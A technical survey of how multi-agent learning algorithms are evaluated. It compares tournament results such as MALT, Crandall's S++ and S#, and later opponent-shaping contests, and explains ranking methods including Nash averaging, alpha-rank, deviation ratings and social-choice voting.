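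### Eleven algorithms and 600 games

In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008) describe a testbed called MALT and an experiment that was, to their knowledge, the largest of its kind. Most earlier experiments had promoted a new algorithm, which typically faced only one or two opponents. Zawadzki and colleagues wanted to survey the field instead, and they took average reward as the most fundamental measure of success.

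Their pool included fictitious play, Q-learning, two versions of minimax Q-learning, AWESOME, Meta and an agent that played at random. It also included three gradient algorithms, GIGA-WoLF, RVσ(t) and GSA, which keep shifting probability towards actions with higher payoffs.

The eleventh entrant, "determined", doesn't learn. Before the match, it computes the Nash equilibria of the one-round game and picks the one with the highest payoff for itself. It then plays its part in that equilibrium in every round. In Chicken it always dares, and a co-player that learns will yield. In the game of Ups and Downs it always plays Down, so it earns 2 against learners when it could have earned 3. Meta's BullyMixed avoids this weakness because it can commit to strategies that are not part of any equilibrium.

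The games came from 13 generators, programs that each produce random examples of one type of game. The types include price competition between firms, wars of attrition and dispersion games, in which the agents need to choose different actions. A third of the 600 games had two actions per player, and the largest had ten. Zawadzki and colleagues rescaled all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Each algorithm played every game against all 11 algorithms, once in each role, which made 11 × 11 × 600 = 72,600 matches. A match lasted 100,000 rounds, and only the last 10,000 counted.

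Q-learning had the highest average reward, at 0.714, followed by RVσ(t) at 0.710. The difference between them was not statistically significant, but both scored significantly higher than the other nine algorithms. Rewards varied so much between matches that even random play, which averaged 0.480, was within one standard deviation of Q-learning's average.

The result surprised Zawadzki and colleagues, who had assumed that modern multi-agent algorithms would beat a classical single-agent one. Q-learning was also the best algorithm, or statistically tied with the best, on 10 of the 13 types of game, compared with 7 for Determined and 6 for fictitious play.

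### Scores by co-player

The best algorithm depended on the co-player. For each co-player, the table lists the algorithm that earned the most against it, along with any others whose earnings were not statistically significantly different.

| Co-player | Best algorithms against it |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | determined, Q-learning, RVσ(t) |
| RVσ(t) | determined |
| GIGA-WoLF or GSA | determined, Q-learning, RVσ(t) |
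| Determined | AWESOME, GIGA-WoLF, GSA, Q-learning, RVσ(t) |
| Fictitious play | GSA, Q-learning, RVσ(t) |
| AWESOME | GIGA-WoLF, GSA, RVσ(t) |
| Meta | determined, GIGA-WoLF, GSA, RVσ(t) |
| Minimax Q-learning (either version) | Q-learning |
| Random | determined, Q-learning, RVσ(t) |

Determined does well against Q-learning and the gradient algorithms, which adapt to whatever it plays. Meta and fictitious play don't appear in the second column.

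Most of the algorithms earned less against their own copies than against other algorithms. Fictitious play had particular trouble against its own copy in dispersion games. The two copies can choose the same action, both move away from it, and then match each other again. In 440 matches across the whole experiment, an algorithm played exactly the wrong action in every scored round. Nearly half of these matches were dispersion games in which fictitious play, AWESOME or Meta played against its own copy.

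AWESOME almost always reached an equilibrium in self-play, as its designers had proved it would, but it received lower rewards there than against other algorithms. All copies aimed for the first equilibrium that a standard solver found, even when another would have given both agents higher rewards. Q-learning has no special provision for self-play, but it had the highest average reward in self-play and did better against itself than against other algorithms.

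The scores for all pairs can serve as the payoff table of a one-shot algorithm game, in which each designer chooses a learning algorithm and receives its average score against the other designer's choice. Zawadzki and colleagues drew 10,000 random subsamples of their matches and looked for pure equilibria in each resulting table. Q-learning against itself was an equilibrium in 90.2% of the subsamples, and Q-learning against determined was one in the remaining 9.8%. In every subsample, random play and both versions of minimax Q-learning were strictly dominated, meaning that for each of them some other algorithm scored higher against every co-player.

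If the other designer uses Q-learning, then, a designer usually gains nothing by switching to one of the other algorithms. But this holds only on average over all the games, whereas Brafman and Tennenholtz's learning equilibrium has to hold for every payoff table. The equilibria also changed when Zawadzki and colleagues looked at one type of game at a time. Determined against itself was an equilibrium for seven types, and Q-learning against itself was one for four. For one type with random payoffs, they found no reliable pure equilibrium.

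### Regret, convergence and security

GIGA-WoLF and RVσ(t) are both proven to have external regret that vanishes in the long run. Q-learning has no such guarantee, but it had the lowest average regret, at 0.008 per round, and exactly zero regret in 89.5% of its matches. The three gradient algorithms had the next lowest averages.

For every algorithm, low regret tended to go with high reward, except in the traveller's dilemma. That game's only equilibrium is one of its worst outcomes, and every algorithm other than the determined algorithm tended to earn more there when its regret was higher.

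Play usually became stable, even for GIGA-WoLF, the least stable algorithm, whose matches became stable 87.0% of the time. Play reached an equilibrium of the one-round game much less often. AWESOME reached one most often, in 54.3% of its matches. Algorithms generally earned more when play was closer to an equilibrium. However, 58.5% of the games had only one equilibrium, so in most games the agents didn't have to agree on which one to play. Zawadzki and colleagues expect that convergence would look different in games with more equilibria.

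Minimax Q-learning earned less than its security level in 28.9% of matches, compared with 1.8% for Q-learning, even though it is designed for the worst possible opponent and this measure should have suited it best. It has to learn the payoffs before it can derive its cautious strategy from them, and Zawadzki and colleagues suspect that it often failed to learn them accurately.

The algorithms' settings may explain part of the ranking. Zawadzki and colleagues took most of them from earlier papers, but RVσ(t) did very poorly with its published settings in their first trials, so they picked more aggressive ones by hand. RVσ(t) then shared first place. They didn't make a similar change for GIGA-WoLF, which did not share first place. Its designer had chosen its step sizes to produce smooth curves in experiments ten times as long as theirs. Q-learning has only three settings, all easy to choose,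 and Zawadzki and colleagues acknowledge that this might partly explain its success.

### Twenty-five algorithms and three game lengths

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with Machines*, tested 25 algorithms on all 144 distinct two-player games in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes. (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's count of 78 treats two games as the same if they differ only in which player is which.) The games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. Crandall and colleagues ranked the algorithms on six measures:

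- the average payoff over all games and co-players;
- the share of co-players against which the algorithm earned more than any other;
- its lowest relative score;
- its share of a simulated population in which successful algorithms spread;
- its results in two kinds of elimination tournament.

Each algorithm has 18 ranks, one for each combination of six measures and three lengths. The table shows some of the algorithms, with their ranks on average payoff and a summary of all 18 ranks.

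| | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds | Mean of 18 ranks | Worst of 18 ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Manipulator | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.7 | 8 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.8 | 20 |
| Fictitious play | 2 | 8 | 14 | 8.1 | 16 |
| M-Qubed | 14 | 20 | 4 | 13.2 | 21 |
| WoLF-PHC | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14.2 | 18 |
| Q-learning | 17 | 17 | 7 | 14.4 | 20 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 11 | 14 | 22 | 15.3 | 23 |
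| Exp3 | 19 | 23 | 11 | 17.2 | 25 |
| CJAL | 24 | 14 | 14 | 17.3 | 25 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 14 | 19 | 23 | 18.1 | 23 |
| Random | 24 | 25 | 25 | 24.4 | 25 |

S++ came first in 15 of the 18 rankings and second in the other three. Every other algorithm dropped to eighth or lower at least once. Generous tit-for-tat, which extends tit-for-tat to any game, does well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the full set of games. It also did worse relative to the others in longer games, where other algorithms had time to adapt to their co-players.

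CJAL and WoLF-PHC ranked next to each other on average payoff in the longest games. This fits Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's finding that the two earn about the same after learning for a long time. In 100-round games, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy did not test, CJAL ranked seven places below WoLF-PHC.

### How S++ works

Crandall, who led the tournament, had also developed S++, which he described in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (2014). S++ starts with a set of ready-made strategies, called experts, and follows one of them in each round. An expert can be a simple rule or a learning algorithm.

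Most of the experts aim at a target, a sequence of one or two joint actions that the players repeat. In the prisoner's dilemma, one target is constant cooperation, and another has the players take turns defecting while the other cooperates. "Leader" experts play their part in the target and punish a co-player that profits from departing from it. They track the co-player's gain and hold down its payoff until the gain is gone. "Follower" experts go along with a target without punishing departures. Of two other followers, one plays a maximin strategy and the other plays a best response to what the co-player has usually done after each joint action. For the prisoner's dilemma, there are four leaders and eight followers.

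With so many experts, trying each one takes a long time, and the constant switching makes the agent hard for a co-player to adapt to. S++ therefore narrows the choice:

1. It calculates each expert's potential, roughly the payoff the expert would bring if the co-player responded as hoped. For a leader, this is the payoff when the co-player plays its best response.
2. It sets an aspiration level α, which starts at the highest potential.
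3. It considers only experts whose potential is at least α.
4. It picks one of these by a rule that tends to keep an expert as long as its payoffs meet the aspiration level.
5. It follows that expert for m rounds, averages the payoff R over those rounds, and updates the aspiration level: α ← λ^m · α + (1 − λ^m) · R. It then returns to step 1.

S++ starts with experts that have high potential payoffs and considers those with lower potential only when its earnings fall short. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 0.6, mutual defection pays 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other agent gets 0. If α starts at 0.6, S++ first considers experts that could earn at least that much, such as the leader that aims for constant cooperation. If the co-player keeps defecting and S++ earns 0.2 a round, α falls below 0.5 after 29 rounds with λ set to 0.99, the value Crandall used. The leader that aims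 to take turns, which has a potential of 0.5, then becomes available.

Crandall also added a safety rule that switches the agent to the maximin strategy if its total payoff falls more than 100 below what it would have received at its security level.

The behaviour of S++ in Chicken depends on its co-player. Against a copy of itself, it first plays for its preferred outcome and then moves to a fair compromise. Against Bully, a strategy that, like determined, relies on its co-player to adapt, S++ learns to give in. Against one of the reinforcement learners in the pool, it gets its preferred outcome.

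The tournament included variants that help show which parts of S++ matter. S, which chooses among experts without narrowing the set first, had a mean rank of 6.4, and a version of S++ with simpler experts had a mean rank of 6.1. Exp3, a standard no-regret method, was much worse at choosing among experts and had a mean rank of 17.2, so good experts alone were not enough to rank well.

When researchers test their own algorithm and it wins, the result calls for caution because they also chose its rivals, the games, the measures and every algorithm's settings. Crandall had developed S++ on ten selected games, however, and the later tournament covered every strict ranking of outcomes in games of this size. S++ also ranked first or second on all six measures at every game length, so a lucky choice of measure is unlikely to explain its success. The result would still be more convincing if another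 group had run the test with its own choice of settings.

### Playing with people

People were a harder test for S++. In Crandall and colleagues' studies, it did not reliably learn to cooperate with them, although it succeeded about as often as people did with each other. An algorithm can therefore rank first among 25 and still have trouble with a kind of co-player that the tournament did not include.

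Crandall and colleagues suspected that S++ needed to communicate, so they built S#, a version that can exchange cheap talk, meaning messages that don't bind either player or directly affect the payoffs. When the co-player proposes a plan, S# first looks for experts that fit the plan and also meet its aspiration level. If there are none, it chooses an expert as S++ would. S# also sends messages that match what its current expert is doing. These can propose a plan, threaten to punish a departure from it, or explain a decision.

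Across three studies, 220 participants played 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns. They did not know whether their partner was a person or S#. In some games the players could exchange messages, but only ones from the fixed list that S# used.

People rarely established cooperation with S# or with one another when they couldn't exchange messages. Allowing messages (cheap talk) doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both kinds of pair. Participants rated S#'s messages about as useful as a human partner's, and many couldn't tell that S# was a machine. S# used more threats and expressions of hate than people did, and less praise.

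Pairs of S# cooperated more than pairs of people did. People often defected after cooperation had been established, which nearly always lowered their own payoff, and a sizable share broke some of their promises. S# usually kept cooperating and did what it had announced. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done almost as well as pairs of S# if everyone had kept cooperating and kept their promises as reliably as S# did.

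They also tried a game with several moves per round, in which two players divide up a set of blocks. A fair split in each round gives both players 18 points. If they take turns getting the best blocks, one earns 40 and the other 10 in each round, so each averages 25. An early version of S#, which could send messages but not respond to them, earned substantially more with people when it was allowed to send messages.

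The fixed list of messages gave S# and its human partners a common language from the start. Strangers in an ad hoc team may not have one. The studies therefore show that cheap talk helps when both sides already understand the messages, but not how an algorithm would establish that understanding with an unfamiliar partner.

### Where the two tournaments disagree

The two tournaments disagree about Q-learning largely because they gave it different amounts of time to learn. Q-learning ranked between 17th and 19th on every measure in Crandall and colleagues' 100-round games, but between 4th and 7th in their 50,000-round games. MALT ignored the first 90,000 rounds, so learning slowly did not hurt Q-learning's results. In MALT, Q-learning was set to make about 400 exploratory moves, four times the number of rounds in Crandall and colleagues' shortest games.

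The ranking also depends on the choice of games. The MALT games closest to Crandall and colleagues' set came from a generator that covers all strategically distinct games in which each player has two actions. On these games, AWESOME, determined, GSA and RVσ(t) did about as well as Q-learning, which had no significant lead. Q-learning won overall because of its results on other types of game.

The two studies also seem to contradict each other on regret. Crandall and colleagues report that algorithms that minimise regret performed poorly, with Exp3, GIGA-WoLF and WMA all having mean ranks of 17 or worse. In MALT, the no-regret algorithm RVσ(t) shared first place, and low regret was associated with high reward. This is partly because the tournaments included different algorithms. GIGA-WoLF was the only one of these four in both, and it wasn't among the leaders in either.

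GIGA-WoLF may have done poorly in Crandall and colleagues' tournament because of the other algorithms in the pool. Several of them, including S++ and generous tit-for-tat, had a mechanism for punishing a co-player, which external regret doesn't account for. Zawadzki and colleagues note that none of their algorithms had such a mechanism. The length of the games doesn't explain the poor result, since GIGA-WoLF's rank by average payoff fell from 14th in the shortest games to 23rd in the longest.

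Crandall's earlier experiments support this explanation. He compared six learning algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma. Those with lower regret tended to earn more against WoLF-PHC and Exp3, which fits the pattern in MALT. Against S, which can choose experts that punish, the algorithms with higher regret earned substantially more. In Chicken, lower regret went with higher payoffs against WoLF-PHC but not against Exp3 or S. Low regret can therefore look like a strength or a weakness in a tournament, depending on how many of the co-players punish.

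Because regret can mislead in this way, Crandall evaluated algorithms by what he calls disappointment. This is the same idea as policy regret, but the alternatives are experts instead of actions or sequences of actions.

The tournaments also produced different results for Meta and Manipulator, two algorithms by Powers and Shoham that switch between similar sets of strategies. In MALT, Meta was not among the best choices against any co-player, whereas Manipulator had the second-best mean rank in the larger tournament. The designs and the co-players differ. Zawadzki and colleagues also mention that Powers and Shoham's own program measured changes in the co-player's behaviour differently from the published description of Meta, which MALT followed.

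In both tournaments, strategies that do not adapt did well on some measures. Determined never had a strictly better alternative in MALT's algorithm game, and Bully came first on three of the six measures in the 50,000-round games. Both benefit from playing against many learners that yield to them. However, Bully ranked 20th on its lowest relative score in those games, and two copies of determined can keep playing for different equilibria forever.

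### Later tournaments

In *Hedging Algorithms and Repeated Matrix Games*, Bouzy, Métivier and Pellier (2018) tried to make results depend less on which players were in the pool. They repeatedly removed the weakest player and deleted the payoffs the others had earned against it, until only one player was left. Their games had random payoffs between −9 and 9 and lasted 100,000 rounds, all of which counted toward the score.

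Q-learning came seventh of nine, even though the games were as long as MALT's. But the two tournaments used quite different versions of Q-learning. In MALT, Q-learning's weight on a new reward fell to 0.01 by round 90,000. Bouzy and colleagues used a weight of 1/t in round t, which is about 900 times smaller at that point, so their version would be much slower to adapt to a change in its co-player. They say they tuned the settings by experiment, so the difference in weights may not fully explain the low ranking.

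In each round, the winner used S to choose between two learning algorithms, M-Qubed, which Crandall had helped develop, and UCB, which picks the action with the highest average payoff plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Bouzy and colleagues tried six algorithms for making this choice, and only S worked well. This result from outside Crandall's group supports the use of S in S++ to choose among experts, but not the step that narrows the set of experts.

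The 2026 tournament by Lee and colleagues covers opponent-shaping algorithms, a newer kind that choose their own updates to steer how the co-player learns. Lee and colleagues entered their own algorithm, DUOS, along with earlier ones such as SHAPER and M-FOS, and a naive learner that treats its co-player as fixed. The tournament used four repeated matrix games and a simple grid game, and its main score excluded self-play. Four algorithms played all five games. On a scale where 1 is the best score in each game and 0 the worst, DUOS averaged 0.815, SHAPER 0.713, M-FOS 0.614 and the naive learner 0.391.

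In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS won in much the same way as tit-for-tat, with the highest average score despite losing six of its eight pairings. In Chicken it came third, but would have come first without SHAPER. SHAPER and M-FOS do not yield, and DUOS does not yield to them, so the three mostly crash when they meet. The naive learner scored much higher than either SHAPER or M-FOS. Lee and colleagues suggest that SHAPER and M-FOS had trained only against naive learners and had mainly learned to exploit them.

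As in Crandall and colleagues' tournament, the researchers' own algorithm won. Lee and colleagues did check their versions of the rival algorithms against published results where they could, and left out two that failed. DUOS had access only to its own payoff table and the record of play, while M-FOS and the naive learner had access to the co-player's policy in the matrix games.

DUOS again came first, with 0.971, in a separate self-play ranking over the four games that were not zero-sum. SHAPER, which was second in the main ranking, came last of the five algorithms with 0.332, below the naive learner's 0.470.

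## Turning tournament results into a ranking

A tournament produces a table of scores, which the organiser must then turn into a ranking. Zawadzki and colleagues ranked algorithms by average reward, while Crandall and colleagues used six measures. The choice of method can affect the ranking even with three entrants. In this invented table, each row lists one algorithm's scores against each co-player, including a copy of itself.

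| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.33 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

A has the highest average. If someone enters a second copy of A under another name, scores against A count twice, so B's average rises to 2.75, A's to 2.50 and C's to 1.75. B now ranks first, although none of the algorithms has changed.

No entrant is the best choice against everyone, either. B earns the most against A, C earns the most against B, and A earns the most against C, so the best replies form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

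### Averages, worst cases and eliminations

The plain average weights all entrants equally, as if the focal agent were equally likely to meet each one, so adding weak entrants can change the ranking, just as adding copies can. Suppose the pool gains an algorithm D that scores 0 against everyone, and that B scores 5 against D while A and C score 1. B now leads with an average of 2.75, ahead of A with 2.00 and C with 1.50, because it scores well against an opponent that no sensible designer would enter.

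Large payoffs also dominate an average. Most of B's total comes from the 5 it scores against A. Dividing each score by the best score against that co-player moves C ahead of B. Some tests with unfamiliar teammates use a similar adjustment.

Ranking algorithms by their lowest score avoids the problem with copies, because repeating a column can't change the minimum of a row. A and C tie at 1, and B comes last with 0. But this ranking depends only on how each algorithm does against its least favorable co-player, so one unusual entrant can decide an algorithm's rank.

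A third approach is to remove weak entrants one at a time, as in the elimination tournament described earlier. C goes out first, and then B beats A by an average of 3 to 2. Bouzy and Métivier (2010), in *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games*, found that elimination changed the ranking in a tournament with twelve entrants and 100 random games. In the longest matches, UCB came first on total score, followed by M-Qubed and S. With elimination, M-Qubed came first, S second and UCB third.

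The ranking also depended on the type of game. Exp3 came sixth in the general games but first both in games where the players had identical payoffs and in games where their payoffs were opposed. A single overall ranking hides such differences. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) therefore lets the evaluation vary with the context. In tests on language models and driving agents, its evaluations were closer to the true evaluation in each context than global rankings were.

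### Letting successful algorithms spread

Evolutionary methods let the pool change. Suppose each algorithm has a share x(i) of a large population. Let s(i) be its average score against that population, and let s̄ be the average over everyone. The replicator dynamics change the shares at the rate

x(i) · (s(i) − s̄).

An algorithm's share grows when it scores above average and shrinks when it scores below average. If A, B and C start with equal shares, A grows at first. This helps B, whose growth then helps C, whose growth helps A again. In this example the swings get smaller, and the shares settle at 1/4 for A, 7/12 for B and 1/6 for C. All three then earn 11/6 per game, so a designer would earn no more by choosing B, even though it has the largest share. In other games, such as ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the shares can keep cycling.

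Airiau and colleagues ran an evolutionary tournament with 10,000 simulated agents, using scores from a round robin over the 57 conflict games. For each place in the next generation, they drew two agents and copied the higher scorer with probability ½(1 + δ/0.7), where δ was the difference between the two scores.

Fictitious play won the round robin. BR, which plays a best response to the co-player's last action, scored 2.951 points per round, and BRFP, which plays a best response to fictitious play, scored 2.949, but this difference was not significant. In the evolutionary tournament, however, BR died out, while BRFP ended with about 58% of the population. Fictitious play ended with 22%, and Saby, which assumes that its co-player responds to its previous action, had the remaining 20%.

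BRFP did well because it outscored both other survivors in direct play. Fictitious play survived because it earned more against BRFP than Saby did, and more than BRFP earned against itself. Results also depended on which other algorithms were present. Agents that always played an equilibrium started as 1% of a population of simple algorithms and took it over. When fictitious play was also present, these agents spread at first and then died out.

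### Solving the algorithm game

The shares 1/4, 7/12 and 1/6 are also the only symmetric Nash equilibrium of the algorithm game, in which designers choose among A, B and C. Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates the payoffs of such a game by simulation and then analyses it like any other game. For example, Zawadzki and colleagues found equilibria this way in MALT.

A researcher can rank the algorithms by regret, which is how much less each one scores against the equilibrium mixture than the best reply would. A, B and C all have zero regret, so they tie. D has a regret of 11/6, and its presence doesn't affect the others because the equilibrium gives it no weight.

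In *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Wellman (2024) applied this to 17 methods for producing negotiators, including three simple hand-written rules. Two players took turns proposing how to divide a pool of goods that they valued differently, and both earned nothing if they failed to agree. The learning methods had finished training before the test.

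In one version of the game, G-Search-IDPPO, which adds a look-ahead search to policies trained in self-play, ranked third by average score but eighth by regret. R-NaD, another self-play method, ranked sixth by average score but third by regret. Li and Wellman prefer regret because success against weak strategies can distort the average. They add that if evaluators have reason to expect co-players with particular flaws, it makes sense to measure regret against those co-players instead.

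An algorithm game can have several equilibria, and the ranking may depend on which one the researcher chooses. Li and Wellman used the equilibrium with the highest entropy, roughly the one that spreads its weight most evenly.

### Nash averaging and its extensions

Rankings based on wins have to deal with cycles too. The Elo system, designed for chess, gives each player i a rating r(i) and predicts that i beats j with probability

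1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i))/400)).

A rating system that gives each player a single number, such as Elo, can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Adding copies of a player to the pool also distorts the predicted win rates. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one player beats another 90% of the time, but Elo predicts only 63% after ten copies of a third player join the pool.

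Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging to solve both problems:

1. Make a table of head-to-head results in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds of winning.
2. Treat the table as a zero-sum game and find the equilibrium with the highest entropy.
3. Rate each player by its average result against that equilibrium mixture.

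If a copy of a player is added, the two share that player's original weight and the ratings stay the same. In the example, B beats A by 4 points, C beats B by 2, and A beats C by 1. These margins give equilibrium weights of 2/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 4/7 for C, and all three have a rating of 0.

C now has the largest weight, whereas B had the largest when only the algorithms' own scores counted. In a table of margins, an algorithm gains as much by lowering its rival's score as by raising its own. This makes sense in chess, but not in a game where both players can gain by cooperating.

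A tiny change in the results can also make the ratings jump. In a three-player example by Balduzzi and colleagues, one player's rating drops from 0, where all three were tied, to about −1.5.

Using each player's own payoffs does not fix the method, because adding a copy of a strategy can then change the ratings. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a game of Chicken. In the equilibrium with the highest entropy, both players swerve with probability 11/12. Adding a copy of "straight" raises the entropy of the equilibria in which one player goes straight and the other swerves, enough that the method switches to one of them and the ratings change.

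*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method whose ratings don't change when copies of an algorithm are added, in games with any number of players and any payoffs. In this method, a mediator draws an algorithm for each designer from a joint distribution that the designers know. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no designer can gain by ignoring the mediator and committing to one algorithm in advance. An algorithm's rating is the average change in payoff from committing to it instead of following the mediator. Marris and colleagues choose the distribution that makes the largest of these changes as low as possible, fix the ratings this determines, and repeat for the rest.

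For A, B and C, the mediator assigns A to one designer and B to the other three quarters of the time, with each designer equally likely to get either one. The rest of the time, it assigns C to both. Each designer then averages 2.5. Committing to A or B would earn 2.25 and committing to C would earn 1.75, so the ratings are −0.25 for A and B and −0.75 for C.

Marris and colleagues also rated language models on 18 tasks from the Livebench benchmark, using data from August 2024. Elo and the plain average gave nearly identical ratings. The deviation ratings tied four models for first place, each strong on a different task.

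### Alpha-rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, return to evolution but simplify it so that only one change happens at a time. Their rule for a single population and two-player games works as follows:

1. All m agents use the same algorithm, until one of them switches to another.
2. The new algorithm either dies out or takes over. Let Δ be what it earns against the old algorithm minus what the old algorithm earns against it. It takes over with probability (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)), or 1/m if Δ is 0.
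3. The process repeats indefinitely, and each algorithm's score is the share of time that the population spends using it.

The parameter α sets how strongly the process favours the higher earner. If α is large, a better algorithm almost always takes over and a worse one almost never does. B then replaces A, C replaces B, A replaces C, and each gets a third of the time. With α = 0.1 and a population of 50, which Omidshafiei and colleagues use for their illustrations, C gets about 55%, B 29% and A 16%. C gets the most time because A beats it by only one point and so usually needs many attempts to take over. C therefore ranks first with these settings but ties with A and B when α is large.

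Alpha-rank gives a unique ranking even when the algorithm game has several equilibria. It also extends to larger groups and to games where players have different roles.

### Treating results as votes

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task or game as a voter that ranks the algorithms. Their method uses only the order of the scores, so the evaluator can combine tasks with incompatible scales.

In the example, each co-player can be a voter that ranks the algorithms by their scores against it. A ranks B first, then A, then C. B ranks C first, with A and B tied for second. C ranks A first, then C, then B. In head-to-head votes, A beats C two to one and ties with B, and C beats B two to one. A is therefore the only algorithm that never loses a head-to-head vote.

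An algorithm that wins every head-to-head vote is called a Condorcet winner, but a set of votes may not have one. An evaluator might require a voting rule to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and, if two separate groups of voters produce the same winner, to keep that winner when the groups merge. Maximal lotteries, which choose a probability distribution over the algorithms, meet both requirements, but no rule that always names a definite winner does.

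Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to the results of eight learning algorithms on 54 Atari games. Rainbow came first under every rule, but A3C ranged from second to fifth. Nash averaging gave a four-way tie based on only four of the games. When they added results for people and random play, Nash averaging gave a different four-way tie that included people, and only one of the original four games still counted. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) combines voting with equilibrium analysis and finds Rainbow strongest on Atari even when an adversary chooses the games.

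The choice of ranking method matters less when one entrant is clearly ahead. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports a contest between language-model agents in which Elo and three voting rules ordered the middle of the field differently but agreed on the very top and bottom. When the six finalists played one another, every method gave the same top three.

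Lanctot and colleagues tested rankings of people who played Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation, by using the rankings to predict the results of 3,000 other games. Copeland's method, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, made significantly smaller errors than Elo, while Borda's method, which awards points for each place in a ranking, made larger errors than Elo.

### What a copy changes

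The table shows how each method ranks A, B and C before and after a copy of A joins the pool. An equals sign marks a tie, and both copies of A always rank together.

| Method | Original pool | With a copy of A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Lowest score | A = C, B | A = C, B |
| Elimination | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Equilibrium share | B, A, C | B, C, A |
| Regret against the equilibrium | A = B = C | A = B = C |
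| Nash averaging on margins | A = B = C | A = B = C |
| Deviation rating | A = B, C | A = B, C |
| Alpha-rank with a large α | A = B = C | B, A = C |
| Unbeaten in head-to-head votes | A | B |

The two copies of A split its equilibrium share of 1/4, so each gets 1/8 and ranks behind C. In alpha-rank, C now has two algorithms that can replace it, so the population spends less time on it. B's share rises to 2/5, while C and the two copies of A get 1/5 each.

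The vote changes because the copy is also a voter. Some voting rules, including maximal lotteries, protect against copied candidates, but an extra voter can still change the result. Adding D would have the same effect because, although D loses to every other candidate, its vote puts B first, which leaves B as the only unbeaten algorithm.

Immunity to copies is not always desirable. If half the agents in a market run A, a designer should give more weight to scores against A. When the designer knows how common each co-player is, an average weighted by those frequencies estimates what an algorithm will earn. Lanctot and colleagues similarly point out that an evaluator may want to weight tasks by importance. Equilibrium methods are more useful when the frequencies are unknown, but they assume that other designers will choose their algorithms rationally.

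### How certain is the ranking?

Every score in the table is an estimate. Deep learning algorithms add a source of variation, because two training runs with different random seeds may produce quite different behaviour. In a negotiation game, for example, the two runs may arrive at different conventions for making offers. Replaying the same matches cannot reveal this variation.

Li and Wellman used ten seeds per method and played each pair of resulting policies 20,000 times. They then drew ten seeds per method at random, with repeats allowed, built a new score table and recalculated all the rankings. They did this a million times. This resampling, called bootstrapping, shows how much the results depend on the particular seeds. The two best methods had regrets of 0.002 ± 0.020 and 0.010 ± 0.046, so their order is uncertain.

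Algorithms should also swap roles, because some games favour one role. Airiau and colleagues had every algorithm play both roles in every game, while Li and Wellman assigned roles at random.

Zawadzki and colleagues ran each match only once so they could include more games and algorithms. This suits a comparison of averages across many games, but it shows little about how much a randomised algorithm's results vary when the same match is repeated. They bootstrapped a 95% interval for each algorithm's average and treated two algorithms as tied if their intervals overlapped. Q-learning and RVσ(t) tied for first place.

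This test is conservative because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is statistically significant. The algorithms faced the same co-players in the same games, so a researcher could compute the difference between two algorithms' scores in each match and bootstrap those differences, which would cancel out much of the variation between games. If one algorithm earned exactly 0.01 more than another in every match, their separate intervals might overlap, but the interval for the difference would exclude zero.

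Averages can hide important differences too. An algorithm that always earns 2 has the same average as one that earns 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions by finding the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Zawadzki and colleagues also checked for probabilistic domination, in which one algorithm's reward is higher than another's at every quantile.

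They used both tools to compare their own version of AWESOME with the original program, in 100 runs of each of ten games against random play. The reward distributions differed significantly in three games, and their version dominated in all three, but they could not find the cause. A ranking may therefore partly reflect an algorithm's implementation.

With many algorithms, some differences will look significant by chance. A tournament of 25 algorithms has 300 pairs, so if all the algorithms were equally good, testing each pair separately at the 5% level would produce about 15 false differences on average.

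The opposite mistake is to read a non-significant difference as proof that two algorithms are equally good. The test may have had too little data. To show that two algorithms are practically equal, a researcher has to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit. If the limit is 0.02, an interval from −0.01 to 0.01 supports equality, while one from −0.05 to 0.15 is inconclusive. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found no significant differences in payoff among their five algorithms, but that alone does not show that the five earn the same.

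## Tests with unfamiliar teammates that no longer learn

Most of the algorithms in the tournaments kept learning while they played. In modern tests with unfamiliar partners, researchers usually train a focal agent, often for millions of steps, and then score it with held-out teammates whose policies are frozen. A frozen policy can still respond to what happens in a game, but its rule for responding doesn't change. The focal agent has normally stopped training too, so it has to rely on what it learned beforehand and what it observes during the test.

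### How the score works

These tests follow the procedure of Stone and colleagues, in which two candidates fill the same empty place in randomly drawn teams and the higher total score wins. In each draw, both candidates get the same task and teammates, so neither has an easier test. The procedure leaves out teams that can't do the task to a minimum standard. Barrett and Stone explain that some teammates are so ineffective that even a very good newcomer couldn't do the task with them, and that leaving them out reduces noise. They also require a statistically significant difference between the candidates, and they allow the scores to be summarized in other ways, such as by the worst result.

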